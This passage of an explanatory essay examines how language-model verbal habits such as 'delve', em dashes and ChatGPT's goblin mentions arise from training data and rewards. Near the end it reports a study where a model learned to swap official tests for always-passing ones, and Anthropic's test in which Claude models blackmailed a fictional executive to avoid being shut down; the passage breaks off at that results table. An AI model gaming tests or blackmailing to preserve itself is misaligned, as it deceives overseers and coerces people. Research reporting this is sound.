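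However, the articles that counted as seen dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from after 2023, the kind of comparison that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged the problem and built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles. This keeps the topic constant, but the versions still differ in date.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Some phrases are such strange mistakes that a model is unlikely to produce them without having seen them. One is "vegetative electron microscopy", a laboratory technique that does not exist. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a scientific paper and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent research, found it in other papers and suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959. In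 that article, "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced the error to two scanned papers from the 1950s. To find out which models had learned it, they had models continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

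The claim that the phrase was in the training data is well supported. A model could write "scanning electron microscopy" from a general knowledge of science, but that knowledge would not lead it to replace "scanning" with "vegetative". As with the Sardinian and Basque words for holly, the match is so long and specific that it is unlikely to be an accident.

The date and source of the error are less certain. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger said the error must have entered with GPT-3, released in 2020, because older models don't produce it. But GPT-2 was also a much smaller model and may have memorized less of its training data. The team's published screenshot shows a version of GPT-3.5, whose training data ran until August 2021. Common Crawl fits the evidence as the source, but the models may have been trained on the same papers from other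 collections.

The phrase also seems to have originated twice. It appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot. A model could have learned it from the old scans, from these papers, or from both.

The phrase also doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the paper it appears in. The first Iranian papers are older than GPT-3, and later authors could have copied the phrase from them, made the same translation mistake or taken it from a chatbot. A spokesperson for the publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that the phrase in a 2024 paper was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the sample in that paper was cellulose made by bacteria, and Elsevier later issued a correction.

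## "Delve" and the em dash

Unlike "vegetative electron microscopy", the word "delve" and the em dash are ordinary English, so their presence in the training data doesn't explain why chatbots use them so often. People have attributed "delve" to the English of Africans who rated chatbots' answers, and the dash to old books that AI companies scanned, but outsiders cannot check either source.

### Raters in Africa

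In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The Nigerian news site TheCable reported that many Nigerians objected. The journalist Alex Hern then suggested a connection between the word and Nigeria, and the programmer Simon Willison summarised the idea on his blog (Willison 2024). Companies such as OpenAI often pay people in countries like Nigeria to compare models' answers, because many people there have excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary, so these workers may have taught the models to favour it. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory".

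The theory needs four things to be true. People in Nigeria or similar countries must have rated the relevant answers, they must use "delve" more than other English speakers do, this must have led them to prefer answers containing the word, and training on their preferences must have made the word more common. Evidence that a company hired Nigerians supports only the first, and only weakly. In McGill OSS's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, the student Lia Erisson objects that moderators in Africa mostly worked on removing sexist, racist and other harmful content.

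### The first study of "delve"

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University examined 26.7 million biomedical abstracts in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward 2024). They looked for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT overused. To measure overuse, they had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one words met both conditions. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.19.

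They then listed possible causes: the pretraining data, the example conversations used in later training, the model's design, the choice of algorithms, the request for scientific writing, and human ratings. They could test only some of these, and only indirectly.

They counted the 21 words in text collections that a developer might have used for pretraining. GPT-3.5 wrote "delves" 183 times per million words in its abstracts. The rate was 3.2 in arXiv abstracts, 0.8 in a collection of mostly news, and 0.5 in Wikipedia. The model was therefore probably not just reproducing the word's frequency in its training data, although none of these collections is OpenAI's actual data.

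They also checked the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian theory, because most of the samples have only about a million words. If "delves" were as rare as it is in Wikipedia, a sample that size would contain it once or not at all, and a sample from a country whose speakers used it four times as often might contain it only twice.

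Juzek and Ward investigated the later stages of training by comparing Meta's Llama 2 base model with the chat model Meta made from it. They measured how improbable the human abstracts and the GPT-3.5 abstracts were under each model. A lower number means the text was more probable.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

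The base model's surprise was about the same for both kinds of abstract. Post-training lowered it for both, but by more for GPT-3.5's abstracts (0.747) than for the human ones (0.565). The drop was also larger for GPT-3.5's abstracts in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The base and chat versions have the same design, so the difference must come from Meta's post-training. But GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides the 21 words, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of human ratings from that of the example conversations.

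In the last part of the study, 201 participants from India saw pairs of abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the 21 overused words and one with none, and chose the better one. They showed no significant preference overall, but they preferred the abstract without the overused words when the other abstract's first sentence contained "delve".

This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but Juzek and Ward did not take it as a refutation. By 2024 many people knew "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, and the participants may have reacted to that. GPT-3.5 had also been told to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites the study as finding that preference training is the most likely origin of the words, but *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) more accurately describes it as leaving the question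 open.

### Do people prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward's second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), had a better design. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and had each write the rest. The post-trained version used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the post-trained version.

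The method also produces false positives. "Radar" was on the list because a few abstracts were about radar, and only the post-trained version stayed on that subject.

Next they tested whether people like such words. The post-trained model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length. One version in each pair had many of the words that post-training had made more common, and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries where companies might hire raters, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these preferred the version with more of the words.

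If people had no preference, a simple test puts the probability of a result this far from 50% at less than 1%. But that test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and reported a highly significant result. However, that result compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, the rate expected if people had no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore some evidence of a preference, but weaker evidence than the simple test suggests.

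Even if this preference is real, training would have to amplify it a great deal. Meta trained Llama 3 on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO). In the ideal case, DPO multiplies the model's odds of giving one answer over another by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. A preference of 52.4 to 47.6 is odds of 1.10. If β is 0.1, a common choice, the multiplier is 1.10 to the power of 10, or about 2.6. That is a noticeable effect, but it is too small to explain why "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they recognised that word too.

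The study does not show that anyone prefers "delve", because the researchers excluded every version containing any of the 21 words from their first study, including "delve". It also does not test the theory about African English, because it had no comparison group, such as American participants, who might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward write that research has not substantiated the dialect theory and suggest two alternatives. One is that raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The other is that raters may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as signs of quality. The experiment could only partly reproduce this haste because it paid $15 an hour, while commercial raters may earn less than $2, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

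The two studies make it plausible that human feedback contributes to the overuse of some words. Rewards can have this effect, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin". None of this shows whether the raters' nationality matters.

### Before and after Nigerian raters lost access

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi 2026) tests the dialect theory more directly. In March 2024, Scale AI cut off Nigerian, Kenyan and Pakistani workers from its rating platform, Remotasks. Jay Chooi of Harvard compared Meta's Llama 2, released eight months before this, with Meta's Llama 3.1, released four months after it. If Nigerian raters had influenced Llama 2, its post-training should have moved it towards Nigerian English, while Llama 3.1's should not have done so.

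Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer the same questions, then measured how much their use of word pairs differed from samples of Nigerian and American English. The scale runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
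| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1 post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Post-training moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from American and Nigerian English, but Llama 2 moved further from American and Llama 3.1 further from Nigerian. Chooi interprets the difference as Nigerian influence on Llama 2 and points out that Llama 2 avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does.

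The result fits the theory, but the differences are tiny and have other possible explanations. Meta has not confirmed that Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2; Chooi infers it from Scale AI's role in the industry. Meta may also have used different example conversations for the two models. The Nigerian and American samples contain different kinds of writing, so a model that became more formal for any reason might seem more Nigerian.

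"Delve" itself does not fit the pattern. Pairs containing the word were about four times as common in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but the Nigerian figure rests on only five pairs. Llama 2's chat version produced seven such pairs, while the post-trained Llama 3.1, made after Nigerian raters lost access, used the word more, with 12 pairs in a slightly larger amount of text. Chooi considers the numbers too small to settle the matter.

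The theory also has trouble explaining the size of the effect. In the Nigerian sample, pairs containing a form of "delve" occurred about 12 times per million. In Juzek and Ward's first study, GPT-3.5's abstracts had about 218 forms of the word per million words, roughly 17 times as many. The comparison is rough because the texts are of different kinds, but a model that had simply learned to write like Nigerians would not use the word so often. The theory therefore requires that training exaggerated the raters' preference for the word. But if training can exaggerate a preference that much, the preference need not have come from a country where the word is common.

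Evidence from other languages also suggests a broader cause. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek had GPT-4.1 continue news articles and compared its vocabulary with the human authors'. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* reports that the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages included a verb meaning something like "emphasize". Nigerian English cannot directly explain the overuse of a Korean or Finnish verb. It could explain it indirectly if a preference learned in English carries over to other languages, but a preference shared by English speakers everywhere could carry over in the same way.

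### Scanned old books

The software engineer Sean Goedecke considered the same theory for the em dash and rejected it. A sample of Nigerian English contained only 0.22 dashes per 1,000 words. A study of English punctuation that he cites gives a modern rate of 2.5 to 2.75 per 1,000, more than ten times as high. If raters had passed on their own punctuation, models would use fewer dashes.

In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke instead proposes that the habit came from books. GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, did not have it, but by mid-2024 GPT-4o used about ten times as many dashes. In between, AI companies were looking for more good text. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Earlier models had probably learned from pirated books, which tend to be recent because people mostly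 pirate what they want to read. Newly scanned books might be older, and in the punctuation study, dash use peaked at about 0.35% in 1860.

Each step is plausible, but the most important one is a guess, since only OpenAI knows when it started scanning books and which books it scanned. Goedecke admits that if scanning began before GPT-3.5, it could not have caused the change. He also doubts that the newly scanned books were older, because many old books are out of copyright and were already available online.

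Goedecke also finds it odd that models would learn punctuation from Victorian books but not otherwise write like *Moby-Dick*. He wonders whether a model could pick up the punctuation of old prose without its vocabulary or sentence structure. Thomason's demand for several shared features rests on a similar doubt.

Goedecke argues partly by elimination. He rejects the idea that em dashes save tokens, because a comma would often be just as short, and the idea that they leave a model more ways to continue a sentence, because other punctuation does this too. He also rejects the suggestion that the blogging site Medium is responsible because it converts double hyphens into em dashes. That could explain why a model uses one character instead of another, but not why it interrupts its sentences so often. These objections are reasonable, but rejecting the alternatives does not support the explanation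 that the dashes come from old books, just as the lack of a known internal cause does not show that a change in grammar came from a lost language.

### The size of the effect

The punctuation study also lets us calculate how much old books could contribute. Its rate of 0.35% for books from 1860 is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, and the modern rate is 2.5 to 2.75, so the older books have at most 1.4 times as many dashes as modern prose.

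A model that only copied its training text would use dashes at the average rate of that text. If half the text dated from 1860 and half was modern, the average would be about 3 dashes per 1,000 words. Even if all of it dated from 1860, the rate would be only 3.5.

In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg 2026), the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg measured how often language models use em dashes. Most models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words each. GPT-4o used 4.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 used 10.62.

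GPT-4o's rate is not far above 3.5, and the two studies counted dashes in different kinds of text, so the calculation does not rule out old books as the explanation for that model. GPT-4.1's rate is about three times the 1860 peak, so something besides copying old books must have raised it, even if old books contributed.

The change over time is an even bigger problem for the theory. If GPT-4o's rate was ten times GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 used only about 0.4 dashes per 1,000 words, far fewer than modern writers do. Replacing all the modern text in its training data with books from 1860 would have multiplied the rate by only 1.4. More than half of the increase just brought the models up to the rate of ordinary modern prose, so GPT-3.5's low rate needs explaining as much as the later models' high rate.

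The calculation uses averages, but individual writers differ widely. *Moby-Dick* has 1,728 em dashes by Goedecke's count, or about 8 per 1,000 words. In eight published essays that Freeburg used for comparison, the rate ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, with an average of 3.23. A model that learned to imitate one dash-heavy kind of writing could therefore reach GPT-4.1's rate by copying alone. But that would be a different theory, and its supporters would have to identify the kind of writing and explain why the model imitates it when asked for an ordinary essay.

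Ordinary web text is not an obvious source of GPT-4.1's em dashes. Erisson found about 1.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in OpenWebText, a public collection that imitates the training data of an early OpenAI model. She considered this high, but GPT-4.1 uses them at more than six times that rate.

### The Markdown theory

Freeburg instead attributes models' em dashes to Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text in which a number sign marks a heading and a hyphen begins a list item. Programmers use it constantly, as do sites such as GitHub and Reddit, whose text model developers value. In Freeburg's account, models learn from Markdown to divide text into units with dashes and other marks. In ordinary prose they cannot use headings or lists, but an em dash is still acceptable, so they keep using it. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

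Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash is not part of Markdown's notation. The theory depends on a model treating hyphens in lists, lines between sections and em dashes in sentences as similar kinds of boundary.

To test it, Freeburg asked twelve models for essays twice, the second time telling them to write plain paragraphs without Markdown formatting.

| Model | Dashes per 1,000 words | With instruction to avoid Markdown |
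|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type from every model's essays, but its effect on dashes varied widely. In a further experiment, Freeburg also told four models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, while GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57.

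These are useful measurements of what the models do, but they do not test where the habit came from. Freeburg did not count dashes in any training data or compare models trained with and without Markdown. The idea that raters like dashes because they make prose seem precise and well organised is also conjecture.

It is also unclear what result would have counted against the theory. Freeburg takes the dashes that remained in GPT-4.1's essays as a sign that the habit survived in a form the instruction did not cover. But the near-disappearance of dashes from Claude's essays could equally suggest that Claude associates dashes with Markdown. The theory attributes frequent dashes to post-training that strengthened the habit, and an absence of dashes to post-training that suppressed it. Freeburg concedes that this makes the theory hard to test. De Decker made a similar complaint about Beekes's Pre-Greek.

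The differences between companies are more informative. If Markdown in the pretraining data were enough to produce the dashes, Llama should use them too, since Meta very probably trained it on plenty of Markdown. Something else that differs between companies must matter, most likely post-training, although their pretraining data differ as well. Will Keleher found that Claude Sonnet strongly prefers spaces around the dash, while OpenAI's models have traditionally left them out (Keleher, *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*). Publishers' house styles differ in the same way, so spacing might be a better clue to a source than frequency, but a company can also change it in post-training.

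Goedecke mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company added more em dashes because people liked them. This supports an explanation based on preferences more directly than any of the outside measurements, though Altman's remark was brief and didn't cover how OpenAI did it or how large the effect was. Removing the habit seems to have been harder. Lamba reports in *The Optionality Trap* that Altman later announced that ChatGPT would obey instructions to avoid the dash, and called this a "small-but-happy win".

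### What base models and open data could settle

The simplest way to separate the theories is to test a base model. If it already overuses dashes, the cause is probably in the pretraining data, which would include both old books and Markdown. If only the post-trained version overuses them, the cause is more likely to be example answers, ratings or rewards.

Freeburg counted em dashes in text from the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used four in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version used none in 9,241. Freeburg concludes that pretraining had given the model a slight tendency to use dashes, which Meta's post-training removed. But the base model's rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, is far below the human average of 3.23, so it is not evidence of an unusual tendency. If both versions were equally likely to use dashes, all four would still appear in the base model's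 text about one time in twenty. Writers often use dashes in pairs, so the four may mark only two interruptions.

DeepSeek V3 would be a better model for this test than Llama, whose finished versions don't have the habit. DeepSeek's base model is public, and its finished version uses 6.95 dashes per 1,000 words. The base model would still need to write the same kind of text as the finished one, which would depend on whether the opening it was given resembled a school essay, a web page or a novel. A recent base model may also have learned the habit from other chatbots' answers on the web.

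Researchers can run stronger tests on models with public training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model for which the research institute Ai2 released the data from every stage of training. Researchers could count "delve" and em dashes in that data, then measure how often the model uses them after each stage. They could test Goedecke's theory by training two small models that differ only in whether their data include nineteenth-century books. They could test Freeburg's theory the same way, removing Markdown instead of the books.

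Researchers have already traced another habit in this way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a version of Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree with users inappropriately after DPO. The preference data for that stage came from other models. In one part of it, a larger model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. If "delve" also became more common during DPO, a rater's dialect could not be the direct cause, although the larger model might have picked up the word from people earlier. According to Ai2, researchers at the company Goodfire have gone further with Olmo by changing one part of its training and comparing the result with the original model.

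Researchers studying a third habit, the phrase "rather than", have examined the preferences themselves. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues 2026) reports that the phrase was seven times as common in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and more common still in papers that GPT models wrote from the same titles and abstracts. The researchers then looked at four public collections of preferences, two with human raters and two with AI judges. They also tested public reward models, which score answers during training, on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained the phrase.

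Both the raters and the reward models favoured the phrase. The paired sentences are particularly good evidence because little besides the phrase could have affected their scores, unlike those of the abstracts in Juzek and Ward's experiments. Instructing models to be honest also made them use the phrase more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a rater who sees one answer at a time barely notices the phrase, or may take it as a sign of care, while someone reading a whole paper has to put up with it repeatedly. They call this a conjecture because the preferences behind GPT and Claude are not public.

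## ChatGPT's goblins

Outsiders who studied "delve" could not see how OpenAI had scored ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI has its own training records. In April 2026 it published an account of how it had used them to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. The word mostly appeared in metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 complained that ChatGPT had used the word three times in four messages, once in the phrase "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

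### OpenAI's investigation

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. Besides the 175% rise in "goblin", they found a 52% rise in "gremlin", so the researcher's examples were part of a wider increase. But OpenAI published only the percentages, so the words may still have been rare. For example, a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers would also be 175%.

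The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with a hidden instruction to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses had, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as those from other personalities. OpenAI concluded that the model was not simply following an internet trend, because a trend would have affected all the personalities more evenly.

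This did not yet show that training had caused the habit. The instruction to use playful language might have drawn out something the model had learned from any nerdy text. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI next took answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interests could not explain this, because the tasks were the same.

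Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour the creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time.

OpenAI had applied this reward only to tasks with the Nerdy instruction, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in answers without it. During training, use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 50 per thousand answers with the instruction, they might have risen from 1 to 5 without it. OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, although anything else that favoured creatures under every personality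 would also have raised both rates.

Finally, OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model writes more such answers. Developers then use some of the model's answers as examples in later training, which strengthens the habit.

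### A habit with no source text

A reward can make a word far more common than it is in any text the model was trained on. In an invented example, suppose a model uses "goblin" in one answer out of 10,000, and each round of training raises the odds of the word by 10%. After 50 rounds, about 1.2% of answers contain it, and after 100 rounds, about 58%. If more fantasy novels in the pretraining data had doubled the starting rate, the model would have reached 58% only about seven rounds sooner.

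The reward can only favour "goblin" if the model sometimes produces the word, but training on almost any large collection of English would ensure that. Someone looking for the novel or forum that the goblins came from would have found many candidates, and removing any one of them from the data would probably have changed very little. The same may be true of "delve".

A reward can even favour text that nobody would write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for meaningless text that reward models score highly. On one leading reward model, their gibberish averaged 33.64 or 43.78, depending on the method, compared with 17.48 for answers by GPT-5. Finding such text took a deliberate search, but the result shows that a high score need not reflect anyone's taste or any existing style of writing.

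The feedback loop further complicates the search for a source. GPT-5.5's training data did contain goblins, so a presence claim about them would have been correct. But earlier models had probably written many of those examples, in which case the examples resulted from the habit before they helped cause it.

Training a new model on an older model's answers does not by itself make a word more common. If 1% of the answers mention goblins and a developer reuses a random sample, the new model should mention them about 1% of the time. The rate grows if the developer selects answers that mention goblins more often, for instance by keeping those with the highest scores. But even random reuse can preserve a habit after the developer has removed the reward that caused it.

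### What outsiders could have found

Outsiders could count the words without OpenAI's help, and the evaluation site Arena plotted their use across successive GPT models. While the Nerdy personality was available, anyone could also have asked it and the default personality the same questions. That would have revealed a difference, but not Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions, because only OpenAI sees all of ChatGPT's traffic. The remaining steps required the rewards, the answers written during training and the example data, none of which OpenAI publishes.

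A public file containing GPT-5.5's instructions for the coding tool Codex showed that OpenAI considered the habit a problem. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the instructions twice told the model not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were relevant. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects some of the many explanations that readers offered. One was that programmers' talk of "cursed" code had spread into the model's other writing. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. His explanation came closest to OpenAI's later account, although OpenAI doesn't say whether human raters had any part in the Nerdy reward.

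*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also describes an hour of tests that gave misleading results. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. Five GPT models mentioned goblins in only two of 50 answers when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester took these results as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause.

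But one-word answers leave no room for metaphors, and the tester had set every model to a high level of reasoning. According to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), Arena found the increase especially noticeable without high reasoning. The tests therefore largely missed the conditions in which the habit appeared.

### The "Research Goblin"

A commenter on an internet forum suggested that ChatGPT got the word "goblin" from Willison's widely read blog. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, Willison (2025) gave GPT-5 that nickname after it had traced the history of a quayside building in Exeter and "just kept on digging". The post appeared on 6 September 2025, two months before GPT-5.1.

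The commenter dropped the idea on learning that people had noticed ChatGPT's goblins in April 2025, because a blog post from September could not have started a habit that already existed. *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Ace Linguist, reports even earlier examples from its writer's chats, with the first "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Thomason applies the same test of dates in requiring that a grammatical feature be older in the source language.

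Dates can test a theory without access to training data, but only if the early sightings belong to the same habit. A single "gremlin" in 2024 could be ordinary English. Frequent use is harder to dismiss, and Ace Linguist's chats contained many gremlins in March and April 2025. The dates rule out the post as the origin of the habit, but it could still have contributed to the later increase if OpenAI trained a model on it.

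The same dates are a problem for OpenAI's explanation. *Why OpenAI's 'goblin' problem matters* reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's personalities in July 2025. Unless training for them began many months earlier, the Nerdy reward cannot have started the habit either, although it could have strengthened it. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1, and describes the reward as one of many small incentives.

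Ace Linguist guesses at an earlier source, Tumblr and Reddit, where people often call themselves goblins or gremlins. OpenAI made a deal in 2024 to use Reddit's content and reportedly made a similar one for Tumblr's. The timing makes the theory possible, but many other texts are also old enough to be the source.

### From one personality to the others

If ChatGPT already used these words before it had personalities, this may help explain why the Nerdy reward affected the other personalities. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins, using thousands of example answers. In some runs, every example came with an instruction to adopt a persona, such as a competitor or a nerdy mentor. In others, they first trained the models to mention goblins without a persona instruction. They then measured how many of the models' answers mentioned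 goblins.

| Training | With the persona used in training | With other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No persona | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No persona, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under one persona could therefore stay almost entirely within it. But when the model already had the habit in its default voice, further training under a persona raised how often the habit appeared outside that persona from 46.4% to 68.0%.

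These models learned from examples, whereas OpenAI attributes the goblins to a reward. Zhao and colleagues used rewards in a separate experiment. They trained a model on programming problems, always with an instruction to act as an expert programmer, and left a loophole that let it replace the official test with one that always passed. The model learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers. When given an instruction not to cheat, which it had not seen in training, it cheated in 53.6%. A reward that developers apply in only one setting can thus change behaviour in others, as OpenAI says happened with the goblins.

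### After OpenAI removed the reward

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This drop would be expected whatever had caused the habit. If Nerdy produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions, moving its users to the other personalities should remove about that share without any change to the model. The drop confirms that the Nerdy instruction brought out the habit, but it does not test the reward's role.

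GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet used the words more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. The increase shows that the habit no longer depended on users choosing Nerdy, and it fits the idea that reused answers had passed the habit on. The instruction in Codex was a stopgap that hid the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without that instruction. Anyone who counts goblins in a newer model therefore needs to know whether a hidden instruction is suppressing them.

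For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. A model trained after these changes would be the closest thing to an experiment. OpenAI has since released models including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but does not appear to have published goblin counts for them.

Even a steep fall in mentions of goblins would not show whether removing the reward or filtering the examples was responsible, because filtering could reduce them whether or not the reward had caused them. OpenAI could test this by training one copy of a small model without the reward, one without the filtered examples, and one with both. Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in the newer models' output, but they cannot run this comparison on OpenAI's data.

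### What the reward responded to

OpenAI has not said how the reward worked or why it favoured creatures. One guess is that the scoring relied on a vague description of the personality. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how models learn to satisfy the wording of such criteria without serving their purpose, for instance by writing long answers with little substance when the criterion is completeness. Mentioning a goblin may similarly have been an easy way to make an answer seem playful.

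It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those instead. Training would still have made goblins more common, because they tended to occur in the answers that scored well. OpenAI could check by taking answers it has already scored, replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem", changing nothing else, and rescoring them. Zamaraeva and colleagues used this kind of comparison for "rather than".

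The blogger Bogdanovici points out that OpenAI also left out the absolute rates and margins of error. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the increase came from the Nerdy instruction, the reward, the reused answers or users who had started to imitate ChatGPT. Those users could create a second feedback loop, since OpenAI may train later models on their conversations.

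## Claude's blackmail and stories about evil AI

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward. Anthropic's Claude models showed a more serious fault in tests in 2025, when they often blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

Such writing was almost certainly in Claude's training data, since the web is full of it. But Anthropic also claims that this writing caused the blackmail, which is much harder to support.

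### The test

In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model plays "Alex", an AI system that handles email for a company called Summit Bridge and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is taking a more global direction, and that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace it that day with a system that has the opposite goals. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair.

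The researchers tried to leave the model no other way out. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that Johnson's likely successors had the same plans. The researchers also kept rewriting the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The results therefore don't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

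The team ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same goals, so being replaced was the only source of conflict.

| Model | Blackmail with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
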